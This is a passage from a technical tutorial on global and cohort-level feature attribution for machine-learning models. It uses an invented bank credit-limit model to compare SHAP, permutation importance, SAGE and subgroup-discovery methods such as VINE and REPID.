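Balance ranks first with 2.4. Age comes second with 1.6, which is 40% of the total.

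The zeros in the table arise because each feature's gains and losses cancel. Someone who knows nothing about a customer guesses a limit of 6. Learning the customer's age raises the guess to 7 for 80% of customers and lowers it to 2 for the other 20%, so the average guess is still 6. This happens for any feature of any model, provided the analyst explains the same cases used as the comparison population. A signed average over everyone is therefore useless for ranking features. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) averages attributions with their signs and then drops the sign, to play down features whose role varies from case to case. At this bank, that method would score both features zero. It can only work if the attributions start from some other reference value.

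Ignoring the signs hides whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, as the earlier example of the two models for elderly customers showed. Arize AI acknowledges that its own example charts have this problem because they use absolute values. *φ-Table* (2025) adds that the standard ranking leaves out how uncertain and how stable the numbers are.

A single bar also combines the strength of an effect with the number of people it affects. None of the bank's customers has an age attribution of 1.6 or −1.6. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) recommends plotting one dot per person instead. In its model of mortality risk, trained on a US health survey of 14,407 people, some medical measurements had little global importance but had large effects on the predictions for a few people.

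Even a bar of length zero doesn't quite prove that the model ignores a feature. Interventional SHAP runs the model on combinations of values that no real case has, and the outputs on those combinations can cancel out the model's behaviour on real cases. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct a function of two features whose data all lie on a ring. The function depends on both features, but they chose its values off the ring so that one feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring. They propose shuffling every column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values, so that the average includes the unrealistic combinations. They prove that a feature whose SHAP values are zero over this larger set is safe to discard. They needed an optimisation program to find the counterexample, so a bank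 is unlikely to run into one by accident, but a developer with something to hide could build one.

### Measuring contribution to accuracy

Permutation importance is the simplest measure of what a feature does for accuracy. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a page from the manual of a widely used programming library, sets out the steps. The analyst measures the model's error on a table of data, shuffles one column so that each row gets some other row's value, and measures the error again. The importance of feature j is the average rise over K shuffles:

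PI(j) = (1/K) × Σ e(k, j) − e

Here e is the original error and e(k, j) is the error after the k-th shuffle of column j. In an example from LMU Munich, shuffling the year in a model of bike rentals raises the model's mean absolute error by 816.

SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) takes more work. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, keep the Shapley formula but replace the prediction with the reduction in error. For a set of features S, they define

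v(S) = E[ℓ(f(∅), Y)] − E[ℓ(f(S), Y)]

where Y is the true answer, ℓ is the measure of error, f(∅) is the average prediction and f(S) is the model's average prediction when only the features in S are known. E means the average over all cases. The SAGE value of a feature is what it adds to v(S), averaged over all the orders in which one could introduce the features. The values add up to the model's whole improvement over predicting the average for everybody. As *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out, the model stays fixed throughout, with no retraining on subsets of features.

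Both measures require the true answers, which the bank's table of limits doesn't contain. Suppose that customers with a high balance can afford a limit of 10 and customers with a low balance can afford 4, whatever their age. The model is right for all customers aged 30 or over. For customers under 30, it is too low by 8 if their balance is high and by 2 if it is low, so its average error over all customers is 1.

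If the bank shuffles the age column, 20% of customers still get a limit of 2. They are different customers, but half of them still have high balances, so the average error stays at 1 and the permutation importance of age is zero. Shuffling the balances raises the average error to 3.4, so the permutation importance of balance is 2.4.

For SAGE, the bank needs the error with each set of features:

- With neither feature, everyone gets 6 and the average error is 3.
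- With age alone, the limits are 7 and 2 and the error is 3.4.
- With balance alone, the limits are 8.4 and 3.6 and the error is 1.
- With both, the error is 1.

Age increases the error by 0.4 if it is added first and doesn't change it if added second, so its SAGE value is the average, −0.2. Balance reduces the error by 2 if added first and by 2.4 if added second, so its SAGE value is 2.2.

| Measure | Age | Balance | What it measures |
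|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 1.6 | 2.4 | Influence on predictions |
| Permutation importance | 0 | 2.4 | Contribution to accuracy |
| SAGE | −0.2 | 2.2 | Contribution to accuracy |

Age shifts limits by an average of $1,600 but doesn't improve accuracy. Permutation importance and SAGE give slightly different values for age because permutation importance shuffles ages between customers, so the model still penalises a fifth of them, whereas SAGE averages age out. A bank that looked only at permutation importance would conclude that age doesn't matter, although it lowers some customers' limits by $8,000.

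Real models show the same split. A textbook chapter, *Feature Importance*, describes a model trained to predict a random number from 50 unrelated features. Its average error was 0.29 on the training data and 0.82 on new data, slightly worse than always predicting the average. The features must have moved the predictions a great deal for the training error to fall so low, but none of them helped with new cases. *Explainable AI for Trees* describes a hospital model that predicted how long procedures would take. One of its features, for a heart rhythm disorder called atrial fibrillation, reduced the model's error at first but made the predictions worse after technology and staffing changed.

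The word "reliance" can cause confusion because scikit-learn and *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) use it to mean a feature's contribution to accuracy. In the sense defined earlier, the bank's model clearly relies on age.

Permutation importance can understate the importance of correlated features, because when the analyst shuffles one, the model can still get much of the same information from the other. The scikit-learn manual gives an example of a cancer model in which every feature looks unimportant for this reason. The manual also recommends measuring importance on data that the model did not train on. If a feature is important on the training data but not on new data, the model may be overfitting.

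SAGE handles overlapping features better, but it still requires the choice described earlier between keeping and breaking the link between them. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with the link kept, so a feature the model never uses can still get a positive value, which they consider desirable in some cases. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) counts giving such features a positive value as a failure to meet a minimal requirement. In practice, Covert and colleagues break the link because that is easier to compute, and they concede that the results then reflect the model's mechanism more than the information in the data.

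They also tested how well the measures track accuracy. For each of five datasets, they retrained models on several thousand subsets of features and checked whether a subset's total importance predicted the retrained model's performance. On German credit data, the correlation was 0.957 for both SAGE and permutation importance. SAGE was best or close to best on every dataset, but its lead over permutation importance was small. They left mean absolute SHAP out of this test. Their judgement that it isn't tied to performance follows from its formula, which doesn't use the true answers.

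### The same model with fewer young customers

Now suppose that only 2% of the bank's customers are under 30, instead of 20%. The same model sets the same limit for each kind of customer, but the average limit rises from 6 to 6.9 because fewer customers get a limit of 2.

| | 20% under 30 | 2% under 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP of age | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| Mean absolute SHAP of balance | 2.4 | 2.94 |
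| Age's share of the total | 40% | 6% |
| SHAP value of age, under 30 with a high balance | −5.2 | −6.4 |

Age has almost disappeared from the chart, although a 25-year-old with a high balance still gets a limit of 2, while a 50-year-old with a high balance gets 10. The young customer's attribution for age has grown, because it is measured against the average customer's limit, which is now higher.

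For this model, if a share q of customers is under 30, age has an importance of 10q(1 − q) and balance has an importance of 3(1 − q). Age is therefore more important than balance when more than 30% of customers are under 30. A bank for students and a bank for pensioners could use the same model, compute its global explanation correctly and get different results for which feature matters most.

A global ranking therefore describes a model together with a population. This also applies to accuracy-based measures. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) gives the example of a model that outputs the value of one feature. That feature's permutation importance differs between two groups because the feature predicts the true answer differently in each. A bank that wants to know whether its model has changed since last year should compute both years' rankings on the same customers, because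 a change in customers can otherwise look like a change in the model.

### Choosing a different summary

Besides the mean, AWS's *Create a SHAP Baseline for Models in Production* lists the median and the mean of the squares as ways to summarise a column of attributions. At the original bank, where 20% of customers are under 30, the median SHAP value is 0.7 for age and 0 for balance, so ranking by the median would put age first for no good reason.

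In *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues studied what happens when developers see several summaries. They first interviewed ten people who used explanation tools at work. All ten used rankings by mean absolute value, though some knew these can miss rare features with large effects.

Seven of the ten came back for the main study. Each examined one of two models, which predicted either whether a person earned over $50,000 or how likely they were to die. They saw the standard ranking first and then a second notebook that added three more:

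- The range is the gap between a feature's highest and lowest attribution.
- The typical range is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles.
- The frequency in the top three is the share of cases in which the feature has one of the three largest attributions.

The features ranked differently depending on the measure. In the income model, capital loss came eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extreme losses. Capital gain came third by mean absolute value but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a smaller mean absolute value (0.43, against 0.73 for capital gain) but was among the top three for 34%.

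Five participants used such disagreements to find things to investigate. One, prompted by the frequency ranking, found patients whose recorded diastolic blood pressure was below 20, which was probably a data error. Participants also became less sure that they understood the model, which Okeson and colleagues had hoped for. Both notebooks had included plots of every individual attribution from the start, but people had still trusted the simple ranking. The main complaint was that comparing four rankings takes time.

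The study had only seven participants and sessions of about an hour, so it provides evidence about how people react to the extra rankings but doesn't show that they reach better conclusions. Everyone saw the standard ranking first, so some of the new doubts may have come from taking a second look.

We can apply the same summaries to the bank example. It has only two features, so the last row counts how often each one has the largest attribution.

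| Summary | Age / balance, 20% under 30 | Age / balance, 2% under 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 1.6 / 2.4 | 0.20 / 2.94 |
| Range | 6.5 / 5.4 | 6.5 / 5.94 |
| Typical range | 6.5 / 5.4 | 0.06 / 5.94 |
| Largest attribution | 20% / 80% | 2% / 98% |

The range ranks age first in both populations, so it would alert the bank to the treatment of young customers however few there are. But one mistyped record would affect it just as strongly. The typical range is designed to resist such errors, but it also excludes young customers once they make up less than 5% of the total. No summary of age attributions alone can distinguish a small group of people from a few mistakes, so someone has to look at the individual cases.

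### When the average describes nobody

Some global explanations are curves instead of rankings. A partial dependence plot, for example, shows the model's average prediction as one feature varies. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) argue in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* that such curves suffer from aggregation bias, meaning that the average effect misrepresents many of the individual effects. The usual cause is an interaction between features, like the one between age and balance in the bank's model.

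At the bank, raising the balance from low to high adds 6 to the limit of a customer aged 30 or over and nothing to the limit of a younger customer. With 20% of customers under 30, the average effect is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8, which is wrong for every customer. If balance had the same effect at every age, the average would be right for everyone.

*From Global to Regional Explanations* (2026), a summary from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, gives an example with bike rentals. Commuters ride mostly at 8am and 6pm, and weekend riders around midday. The global curve for the hour of the day blends these two patterns, so it doesn't fit either group.

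Aggregation bias can also hide unequal treatment. Herbinger and colleagues trained a model to reproduce the risk categories that COMPAS, a commercial system used in US courts, had assigned to 3,373 defendants. Over all defendants, the predicted risk was only slightly higher for African-American than for white defendants. The gap was larger among defendants over 32 with many prior crimes and among younger ones with few. Because the model only imitates COMPAS scores, these results don't show how COMPAS itself works. Herbinger and colleagues' method, GADGET, searches for groups within which the effects are nearly uniform, so that each group's average is accurate.

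### Getting a global explanation from local ones

Arize AI repeats Dhinakaran's warning that having local explanations doesn't automatically give a team global or cohort ones. Whether this is true depends on which local explanations the team has.

The feature with the largest attribution for one prediction may not be the most important across all predictions. For a customer under 30, for example, age has the largest attribution, although balance ranks first for the bank as a whole. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tests whether people understand this by showing them the attributions for one credit applicant and asking whether the on-time payment rate is the most important factor for all applicants. The possible answers include "Cannot tell from this explanation".

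The warning doesn't apply to a team that has stored SHAP values for all its customers, since the team can average them as the bank did. Arthur, another monitoring company, builds its global explanations this way, and so does AWS. Arize's own product ranks features by average absolute SHAP value and has filters for viewing importance within a cohort.

Many systems don't store the values, though. Saving them is optional in AWS's monitoring tool, according to AWS's *Parameters to Monitor Attribution Drift*. Pega's decision-making software did not write its explanation files to storage before the 2025 version, and the files now cover a sample of the model's runs.

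A random sample is fine for this purpose, but the explanations a bank computes on demand aren't one. Suppose the bank explains a limit only when a customer complains, and half of the complaints come from people under 30. Averaged over the complaints, age has an importance of 2.5 and balance 1.95, which reverses their true ranking. The bank could correct this by weighting each age group by its share of all customers, but only if every group includes some people who complain and they are typical of their group.

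SHAP values don't depend on the true answers, so they cannot determine measures based on accuracy. Suppose customers under 30 really could afford only 2. Every SHAP value would stay the same, but the model would now make no errors. Shuffling the ages would raise its average error from 0 to 1.6, so the permutation importance of age would be 1.6 instead of 0.

Local explanations can be averaged to get SAGE, but only if they explain each case's error instead of its prediction. Covert and colleagues show that this average equals SAGE exactly, but computing it took them between 100 and 10,000 times as many runs of the model as computing SAGE directly. *Regional Explanations* (2026) similarly points out that local SHAP values don't yield Shapley effects, a global measure that divides up the variance that features explain. Shapley effects start from a different v(S) than local SHAP values do.

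### What a check before release can catch

A global explanation is most useful before release for finding unexpected heavy reliance on a feature, such as the credit-limit model's reliance on age in Dhinakaran's article. A reviewer at the original bank who saw that age had 40% of the total importance would probably ask why. A clearly nonzero interventional value for a column the bank meant to exclude is even more informative, because it proves the model still uses that column.

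Comparing a new version's feature ranking with the old one's can reveal other problems, but some change is normal. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) trained 100 models to predict credit card default and ranked the features of each by total absolute SHAP value. The customer's existing credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. Features in the middle of the ranking changed position much more. A reviewer should therefore investigate a new top feature but needn't worry when the eighth and eleventh change places.

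Age may also rank higher than it should in some models. Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, reports that SHAP values in random forests, which combine many decision trees, are biased towards high-entropy features. These are roughly the features with values spread over many possibilities, such as age in years, unlike a yes-or-no column. Loecher corrects for this bias by splitting the sample, which also helps to detect overfitting on particular features.

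A reviewer who wants to know whom a feature harms needs a chart that shows whether the feature raised or lowered each prediction. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Credit Risk Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025) used SHAP summary plots to compare three credit models and found that the random forest treated young borrowers as risky. If only 2% of a bank's customers were under 30, a reviewer could easily miss the same pattern in a plot of all customers and would have to look at the young customers separately.

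## Cohort explanation: which features matter within a chosen group

To look at young customers separately, an analyst can take the SHAP values behind the global chart and average them over fewer people. For a group C with n(C) members, the importance of feature j is

I(j, C) = (1/n(C)) × Σ |φ(j, x)|

where the sum runs only over the cases in C. The group can be any set of cases that somebody has a reason to ask about. Cavus, Stańdo and Biecek (2023), in *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer*, use a model that estimates the chance that a shot will score. They average its SHAP values over the shots of one team or one player, and call the result "glocal" because it lies between global and local.

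### How the groups add up to the whole

For the bank's original model, the group averages are as follows, in thousands of dollars (the bank is still invented):

| Group | Share of customers | Importance of age | Importance of balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 20% | **4.0** | 1.2 |
| 30 or over | 80% | 1.0 | **2.7** |
| Everyone | 100% | 1.6 | **2.4** |

Balance ranks first for the bank as a whole and for older customers. The global ranking does not show that the order reverses for customers under 30, for whom age matters more than three times as much as balance.

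The last row is the average of the other two, weighted by the size of the groups. For age, 0.2 × 4.0 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.6, and for balance, 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 2.7 = 2.4. In general,

I(j) = Σ [n(C)/n] × I(j, C)

where the sum runs over a set of groups that don't overlap and together include every case. The equation is exact for any model, because it only rearranges the terms of one long sum. It does require all the SHAP values to use the same comparison population.

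A global chart can hide which features matter in a small group because it weights each group by its share of customers. If only 2% of the bank's customers are under 30, age has an importance of 4.9 for them and balance 1.5. In the global figure for age, that 4.9 has a weight of 0.02, so it contributes only 0.1 to the total of 0.20.

An analyst can also average the signed attributions within each group, as with the balance-only model earlier. At the original bank, customers under 30 average −4.0 for age and 0 for balance, while older customers average +1.0 and 0. Within each group, the two averages add up to the difference between the group's average limit (2 for younger customers, 7 for older ones) and the overall average of 6. The entire $5,000 gap between the groups therefore comes through the age input.

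The signs of SHAP values also matter because a feature can push predictions in opposite directions in different cohorts. Meng, Larke and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Inflammation Prediction Model via Tag-based Cohort Explanation*, illustrate this with a hypothetical disorder that mostly affects people with a low body mass index who get too little potassium and people with a high one who get too much. As potassium intake rises, a good model would predict lower risk in the first group and higher risk in the second. Potassium could have the same mean absolute SHAP value in both groups, in which case only a chart that includes direction would show the difference.

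### Comparing a group with itself

All the figures so far come from comparing young customers with everyone at the bank. An analyst who wants to understand young customers might instead compare them with each other, using only customers under 30 as the comparison population. They all have a limit of 2, so the average is also 2, and age and balance both score zero because there is no gap to divide between them.

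If the analyst does the same for customers of 30 or over, balance scores 3 and age scores zero. Age has now disappeared from both charts, although it lowers some customers' limits by $8,000. The weighted sum for age is 0 instead of 1.6, so the equation above no longer holds. (The sum for balance happens to remain 2.4.)

A third option is to compare the young customers only with older ones. The model and the people being explained are the same in every row of this table:

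| Comparison population for customers under 30 | Age | Balance | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 4.0 | 1.2 | Why do their limits differ from the bank's average? |
| Customers of 30 or over | 5.0 | 1.5 | Why do their limits differ from older customers' limits? |
| Customers under 30 | 0 | 0 | Why do their limits differ from each other? |

Merrick and Taly (2019) connect the rows in *The Explanation Game* by proving that an interventional SHAP value is the average of attributions that each compare the case with one member of the comparison population. When the bank explains a young customer's limit, 80% of these comparisons are with older customers, and age's average attribution is 5.0. The other 20% are with other customers under 30, and age's attribution is 0. The SHAP value for age is therefore 0.8 × 5.0 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.0.

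The calculation also shows why any feature that defines a group may get zero attribution within it. Interventional SHAP measures a feature's effect by swapping in values from the comparison population. If everyone in that population has the same value, the swap changes nothing. The constructed model uses only whether a customer is under 30, so age gets zero attribution. If the model used age in years, customers under 30 would still range from 18 to 29, and age's attribution would usually shrink but not to zero.

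Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, found both effects in real data. They trained a neural network on a US health survey to predict whether people would die within 15 years, then explained its predictions for men aged 62 to 75. Age and gender were prominent when these men were compared with the general population. When they were compared with other older men instead, gender no longer mattered, the attributions for age centred on zero, and the ranking of the other features changed. For one 74-year-old man, physical activity became much more important.

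They recommend choosing comparison populations by meaningful features that people typically can't change, such as age and gender. These features then lose importance in the explanation, which they consider an advantage because patients can't reduce their risk by becoming younger. That is sensible for a doctor who wants to know what a patient could do differently. Researchers who study biological ageing have a similar reason to compare people with others of their own age. *Explainable machine learning framework to predict personalized physiological aging* does this to find which laboratory results make someone look older or younger than their peers. *A sex-adjusted 7-biomarker clinical aging clock for translational preventative medicine* compares each patient with healthy people within about two years of the patient's age.

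An audit for reliance on age checks whether the model treats young people differently from others, so the comparison population has to include those others. Age and sex are protected characteristics in US credit law, and an auditor who followed the recommendation of Chen and colleagues would remove the differences being audited from the comparison.

*CohEx* builds the within-group comparison into its method. Meng and colleagues argue that if two models make identical predictions for everyone in a group, they should get the same explanation for that group, even if their predictions differ outside it. They call this property "cohort locality" and object that averaging ordinary attributions lets the model's behaviour outside the group affect the explanation.

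We can test this principle on a second model that gives every customer a limit of 2. It agrees with the bank's model about everyone under 30, so cohort locality requires the two models to have the same explanation for that group. But the bank's model gives younger customers lower limits than older ones, and the second model does not. To tell them apart, an auditor needs the information from outside the group that cohort locality excludes as a leak.

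The within-group comparison is still useful for finding features that a model doesn't use for a group. No young customer's limit depends on their balance, and the zero in the last row of the table would show the bank this. When the bank compares young customers with everyone, balance scores 1.2 because SHAP also counts what the balance adds before the age is known.

A cohort explanation can also help in an audit if the sensitive feature is not the one that defines the group. *Technical Report* (2026) uses its own measure of explanatory power, not SHAP, to study sex and race within three age groups in the COMPAS data. Sex explains more than race among defendants under 25 (0.103 against 0.035), but less among those over 45 (0.026 against 0.100). Because age defines these groups, comparing people within them reveals little about the effect of age.

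### Reading a cohort chart

Monitoring software usually shows the cohort's values next to the global ones. In Arize AI's product, a blue line shows a feature's importance within the cohort and a yellow mark shows its importance over all predictions. If the line ends near the mark, the feature matters about as much in the group as overall. According to the company's documentation, a large difference may indicate bias, an anomaly or a pattern unique to the group.

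For the bank's under-30s, the line for age would run to 4.0, well past the mark at 1.6, and the line for balance would stop at 1.2, half way to the mark at 2.4. For customers of 30 or over, the lines would end at 1.0 and 2.7, much closer to the marks. This is partly because these older customers make up 80% of the average they are compared with. A group that includes most of the cases will always look fairly normal on such a chart, so it helps to plot the group against everybody outside it as well. Microsoft's dashboard makes this easier by showing several groups side by side, with bars coloured by cohort.

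The chart may not state which comparison population the attributions are based on, so the analyst has to check. SHAP's *bar plot*, a notebook in the software's documentation, demonstrates the cohort function on income data for 2,000 people. The code first computes SHAP values for everyone, with the whole table as the comparison population. It then splits the values into men and women and takes the mean absolute value for each group. The function only divides up existing values, so in this example it answers the first question in the table above. To compare women only with other women, an analyst would have to compute new SHAP values with the women's rows as background data.

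The function can also choose the groups by fitting a decision tree that separates cases with different SHAP values. The plot shows the number of cases in each group in brackets, which is worth reading before the bars. In another example in the SHAP documentation, with 500 rows of random numbers, one of the three automatically chosen groups has only 12 cases.

### Using cohorts to validate a model

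A cohort chart can help a validation team work out why a model serves one group worse than another. Suppose again that what customers can afford depends only on their balance, so that the model's predictions are right for everyone aged 30 or over but too low by an average of 5 for customers under 30. Age has an importance of 4.0 in the under-30s' chart and 1.0 in the other group's, so the team would investigate age first.

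The charts don't yet prove this, because they would look the same if young people really could afford only 2. The team can find out by changing the young customers' ages to 30 or over, running the model again and comparing the new limits with what those customers could afford. The average error in their limits will fall from 5 to 0 if young people can afford as much as older ones with the same balance, and rise from 0 to 5 if they can afford only 2.

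Another approach is to explain the model's performance instead of its predictions. *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (2026) scores each case by how well the model performs on cases of that kind, trains a second model to predict the score, and computes SHAP values for the second model. Features with high SHAP values show where the first model does well or badly, but the first model doesn't necessarily use them.

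In Arize AI's credit-score example, "charges" ranks first for users under 30 but not overall. The company suggests comparing these users with another group, such as people over 50, to find unexpected relationships between the inputs and the output. It doesn't define "charges" or give figures for how well the model predicts outcomes for either group. A chart for a single prediction shows charges lowering the probability of default and age raising it, but we can't tell from one case whether charges have the same effect for other young users.

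Two age groups can have different top features even if the model applies the same rule to both. Suppose a model subtracts one point from anyone's score for every $100 of monthly charges, and charges average $500 in both groups. Half of the young users have charges of $100 and half have $900, while older users have either $450 or $550. The mean absolute SHAP value of charges is 4 points for young users and 0.5 for older ones, because the young users' charges vary more. Charges could therefore rank first among the features for young users and near the bottom for older ones.

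This matters if the team is considering separate models, which Arize AI suggests when cohorts differ. In the example with one rule for all, a model for young users would probably learn the same rule from fewer records. In the bank's case, a separate model for young customers could learn to use their balances, but so could a better single model trained on all customers. The charts may be a reason to try splitting the model, but to decide, the team has to compare the accuracy of the separate and single models on young customers whose records it held back from training.

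Separate models sometimes help. *Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms* trained one model on women, one on men and one on both. The top feature was a measure of the aneurysm's curvature in the women's model and peak stress on the artery wall in the men's. In the general model, centroid distance came first and curvature second. These rankings describe three models trained on different patients, so they aren't cohort explanations of the general model. Those would require averaging the general model's attributions separately for women and men. Splitting also has the drawback described earlier for age-based scorecards, that the feature used to make the split can disappear from every chart.

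### Small groups

If a bank has only 12 customers under 30 and wants to describe just those 12, averaging their SHAP values is enough. Sampling error becomes a problem when the bank uses the 12 to represent a larger group, such as next year's young applicants. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, a 2020 paper on a related measure, notes that its estimates become less certain as the subpopulation gets smaller.

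The usual 95% confidence interval for an average is

mean ± 1.96 × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the values and n is the number of cases. For a group of 12, the multiplier should be about 2.2 instead of 1.96. If half of the 12 young customers have high balances, their attributions for age have sizes of 5.2 and 2.8, and the interval is 4.0 ± 0.8. Balance has a size of 1.2 for all of them. So even 12 customers are enough to show that age matters more than balance for this group, because the difference is large and the values don't vary much.

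One unusual customer can make a small group much less informative. Suppose the model also uses income, which has an attribution of size 0.5 for 11 of the customers and 12.5 for the twelfth. The average is 1.5, so income ranks above balance, whose average is 1.2. The analyst can check this ranking with a bootstrap, which means drawing 12 customers at random from the original 12 many times, allowing repeats within each draw, and recalculating the averages each time.

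If a draw includes the unusual customer k times, income's average is 0.5 + k. About 35% of draws leave this customer out, so income averages 0.5 in those draws and ranks below balance. The middle 95% of the averages runs from 0.5 to 3.5. The bank therefore can't say which of the two features matters more for young applicants in general, although the chart ranks them clearly. It should look at the unusual customer's record first.

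Feature rankings from small samples can be stable. *φ-Table* compared global rankings from 50, 100 and 300 cases with a reference ranking from up to 600, and found that they were stable even at the smaller sizes. That result for global rankings doesn't guarantee stability in a small subgroup with a few extreme members.

A bootstrap of already computed SHAP values also misses some errors. Software often estimates the values from a sample, and taking absolute values turns the resulting noise into apparent importance. If a feature's true attribution is zero in every case, but the estimates are +0.5 for half of the cases and −0.5 for the other half, the mean absolute value is 0.5. More cases don't fix this, but more precise estimates of each value do.

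Comparing the members of a group only with each other adds another source of error, because a small group provides few reference cases. Merrick and Taly explained one prediction of a bike rental model by comparing it with 100 randomly chosen cases. The hour of the day got an attribution of −10, with a 95% interval from −36 to 15. When they used the full test set instead, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1, which excludes −10. A bank that compared 12 young customers only with each other would have even fewer reference cases.

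In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) construct confidence intervals for mean absolute SHAP in a more demanding setting, where the goal is to measure how much a feature contributes to the true relationship between inputs and outcomes. A model only approximates that relationship, so its errors bias the estimate, and the usual corrections fail because the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero. The researchers replace the absolute value with a smooth curve that approaches it as the amount of data grows, and prove that the resulting intervals are valid for large samples.

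A bank auditing a model it already uses doesn't need this method, because it wants to explain that model, including its mistakes. But an interval computed for one fitted model may not show whether a feature affects the outcome. In a synthetic test in *Inferring feature importance with uncertainties in high-dimensional data* (2021), bootstrap intervals for two features included zero although both affected the outcome. The fitted model had greatly underestimated their effects, and resampling the data used to explain it could not correct that.

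### Group metrics and cohort Shapley

Cohort explanations are easy to confuse with fairness metrics, which compare a model's outputs or errors between groups. The bank's average limits of 2 and 7 are a simple fairness metric, and they show a gap but not which features produced it. Microsoft's *Use the Responsible AI dashboard in Azure Machine Learning studio* describes fairness metrics and feature importance as separate components, though a user can define a cohort once and apply it throughout the dashboard.

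*CardioMeta*, a 2026 system that predicts diabetes, high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease, missed 26.8% of cardiovascular cases among people aged 18 to 44 and 32.6% among those aged 65 or over. Its published SHAP chart is divided by disease instead of age, so it can't show why the model misses more cases among older people. The researchers could investigate this by comparing attributions for missed and detected cases within each age group.

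A model can also rely on a group's defining feature without changing the group's average output. Suppose a bank's model raises the limits of young customers with low balances by $1,000 because of their age, and lowers the limits of equally many young customers with high balances by the same amount. The average limit for young customers doesn't change, so comparing averages misses the effect. Mean absolute SHAP detects it, provided the analyst compares young customers with older ones.

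Cohort Shapley, the method from Mase and colleagues that can detect proxies, explains single cases by averaging predictions over similar people, so it is not a cohort explanation either. As *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) points out, this calculation needs only the predictions, not the model. An outside auditor could use it on a table of customers and their limits without running the bank's software. The auditor still has to decide who counts as similar. An exact match is enough for a yes-or-no feature, but for age and fare in data on 1,045 Titanic passengers, Mase and colleagues counted people as similar if they differed by less than a tenth of the feature's range.

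The groups of similar people shrink as the number of features grows, and the group that matches on every feature may contain only the customer in question. Mase and colleagues acknowledge that averages over so few people can be poorly determined, but consider them better than predictions for impossible combinations of features. They also warn that a large value for a protected characteristic calls for further investigation and isn't proof of redlining. To turn the results into a cohort explanation, the auditor would average them over a chosen group, such as everyone under 30, as with ordinary SHAP values.

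## Finding the groups in which a model uses features differently

Someone had to choose the group for every cohort chart so far. The chart for customers under 30 revealed a difference, but the analyst chose that group because they already suspected that the model treated young people differently. An analyst without that suspicion may choose groups that hide the difference completely.

Suppose a second bank, also invented, uses three features: whether a customer's balance is high or low, whether they live in the city or the country, and whether they own or rent their home. Each feature divides the customers in half, and none is related to the others. The model sets these limits, in thousands of dollars:

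| | Owners | Renters |
|---|---|---|
| **City** | 9 if balance is high, 3 if low | 6 |
| **Country** | 6 | 9 if balance is high, 3 if low |

For half of the customers, the balance changes the limit by 6. For the other half it makes no difference. With all customers as the comparison population, the mean absolute SHAP values are:

| Group | Balance | Location | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
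| City, country, owners or renters (each alone) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| City owners and country renters | **2.0** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| City renters and country owners | **1.0** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An analyst who compares city with country, and then owners with renters, gets four charts identical to the global one. The difference in feature use appears only when the analyst groups people by location and housing together.

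Checking every combination of attributes by hand soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible groups, because a group can require, exclude or ignore each attribute. *VINE* (Britton, 2019) accepts that choosing groups by hand is useful, but points out that they may not be the groups the model treats differently. Several methods therefore search for the groups automatically.

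### Grouping cases by how their predictions respond

VINE and its successor REPID start from effect curves. An effect curve, which research papers call an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, shows how one customer's prediction changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. At the original bank, the curve for balance rises from 4 to 10 for a customer aged 30 or over and stays at 2 for a younger one. A partial dependence plot is the average of these curves.

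VINE takes one feature at a time and works in three steps:

1. It clusters the cases whose curves have similar slopes.
2. For each cluster, it fits a decision tree with a single split that best separates the members from everybody else. The split serves as a description, such as "age under 30".
3. It merges clusters whose descriptions use the same feature and direction and nearly the same threshold.

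Britton compared the slopes of the curves because comparing their heights produced groups that a person would recognise as wrong. For example, two customers can have very different limits and still gain the same amount from a higher balance.

In *REPID*, Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) object that VINE's user has to choose the number of clusters, and that the cluster descriptions can overlap because VINE finds each one separately. In their simulated example, VINE worked well with two clusters. When it started with five and merged them into three, some clusters still contained curves of quite different shapes.

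REPID finds the groups and their descriptions together, by splitting the data as a decision tree does. It first centres each curve by subtracting the curve's own average, so that only the shape remains. It then measures how much the curves in a group C differ from each other:

R(C) = Σ Σ [c(x, k) − c̄(k)]²

Here c(x, k) is the height of case x's centred curve at the k-th value of the feature, c̄(k) is the group's average height there, and the sums run over all cases in C and all values k. REPID tries every possible split on every other feature and keeps the one that gives the lowest total R for the two parts. It then splits each part in the same way until the improvement or the groups become too small.

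We can apply this to ten customers of the original bank, eight of them aged 30 or over. The centred curve for balance runs from −3 to +3 for the older customers and is flat at 0 for the younger ones, so the average runs from −2.4 to +2.4. R is therefore 8 × (0.6² + 0.6²) + 2 × (2.4² + 2.4²) = 28.8. Splitting the customers at age 30 makes all the curves within each part identical and reduces R to 0, so REPID can find the right groups without anyone suggesting age.

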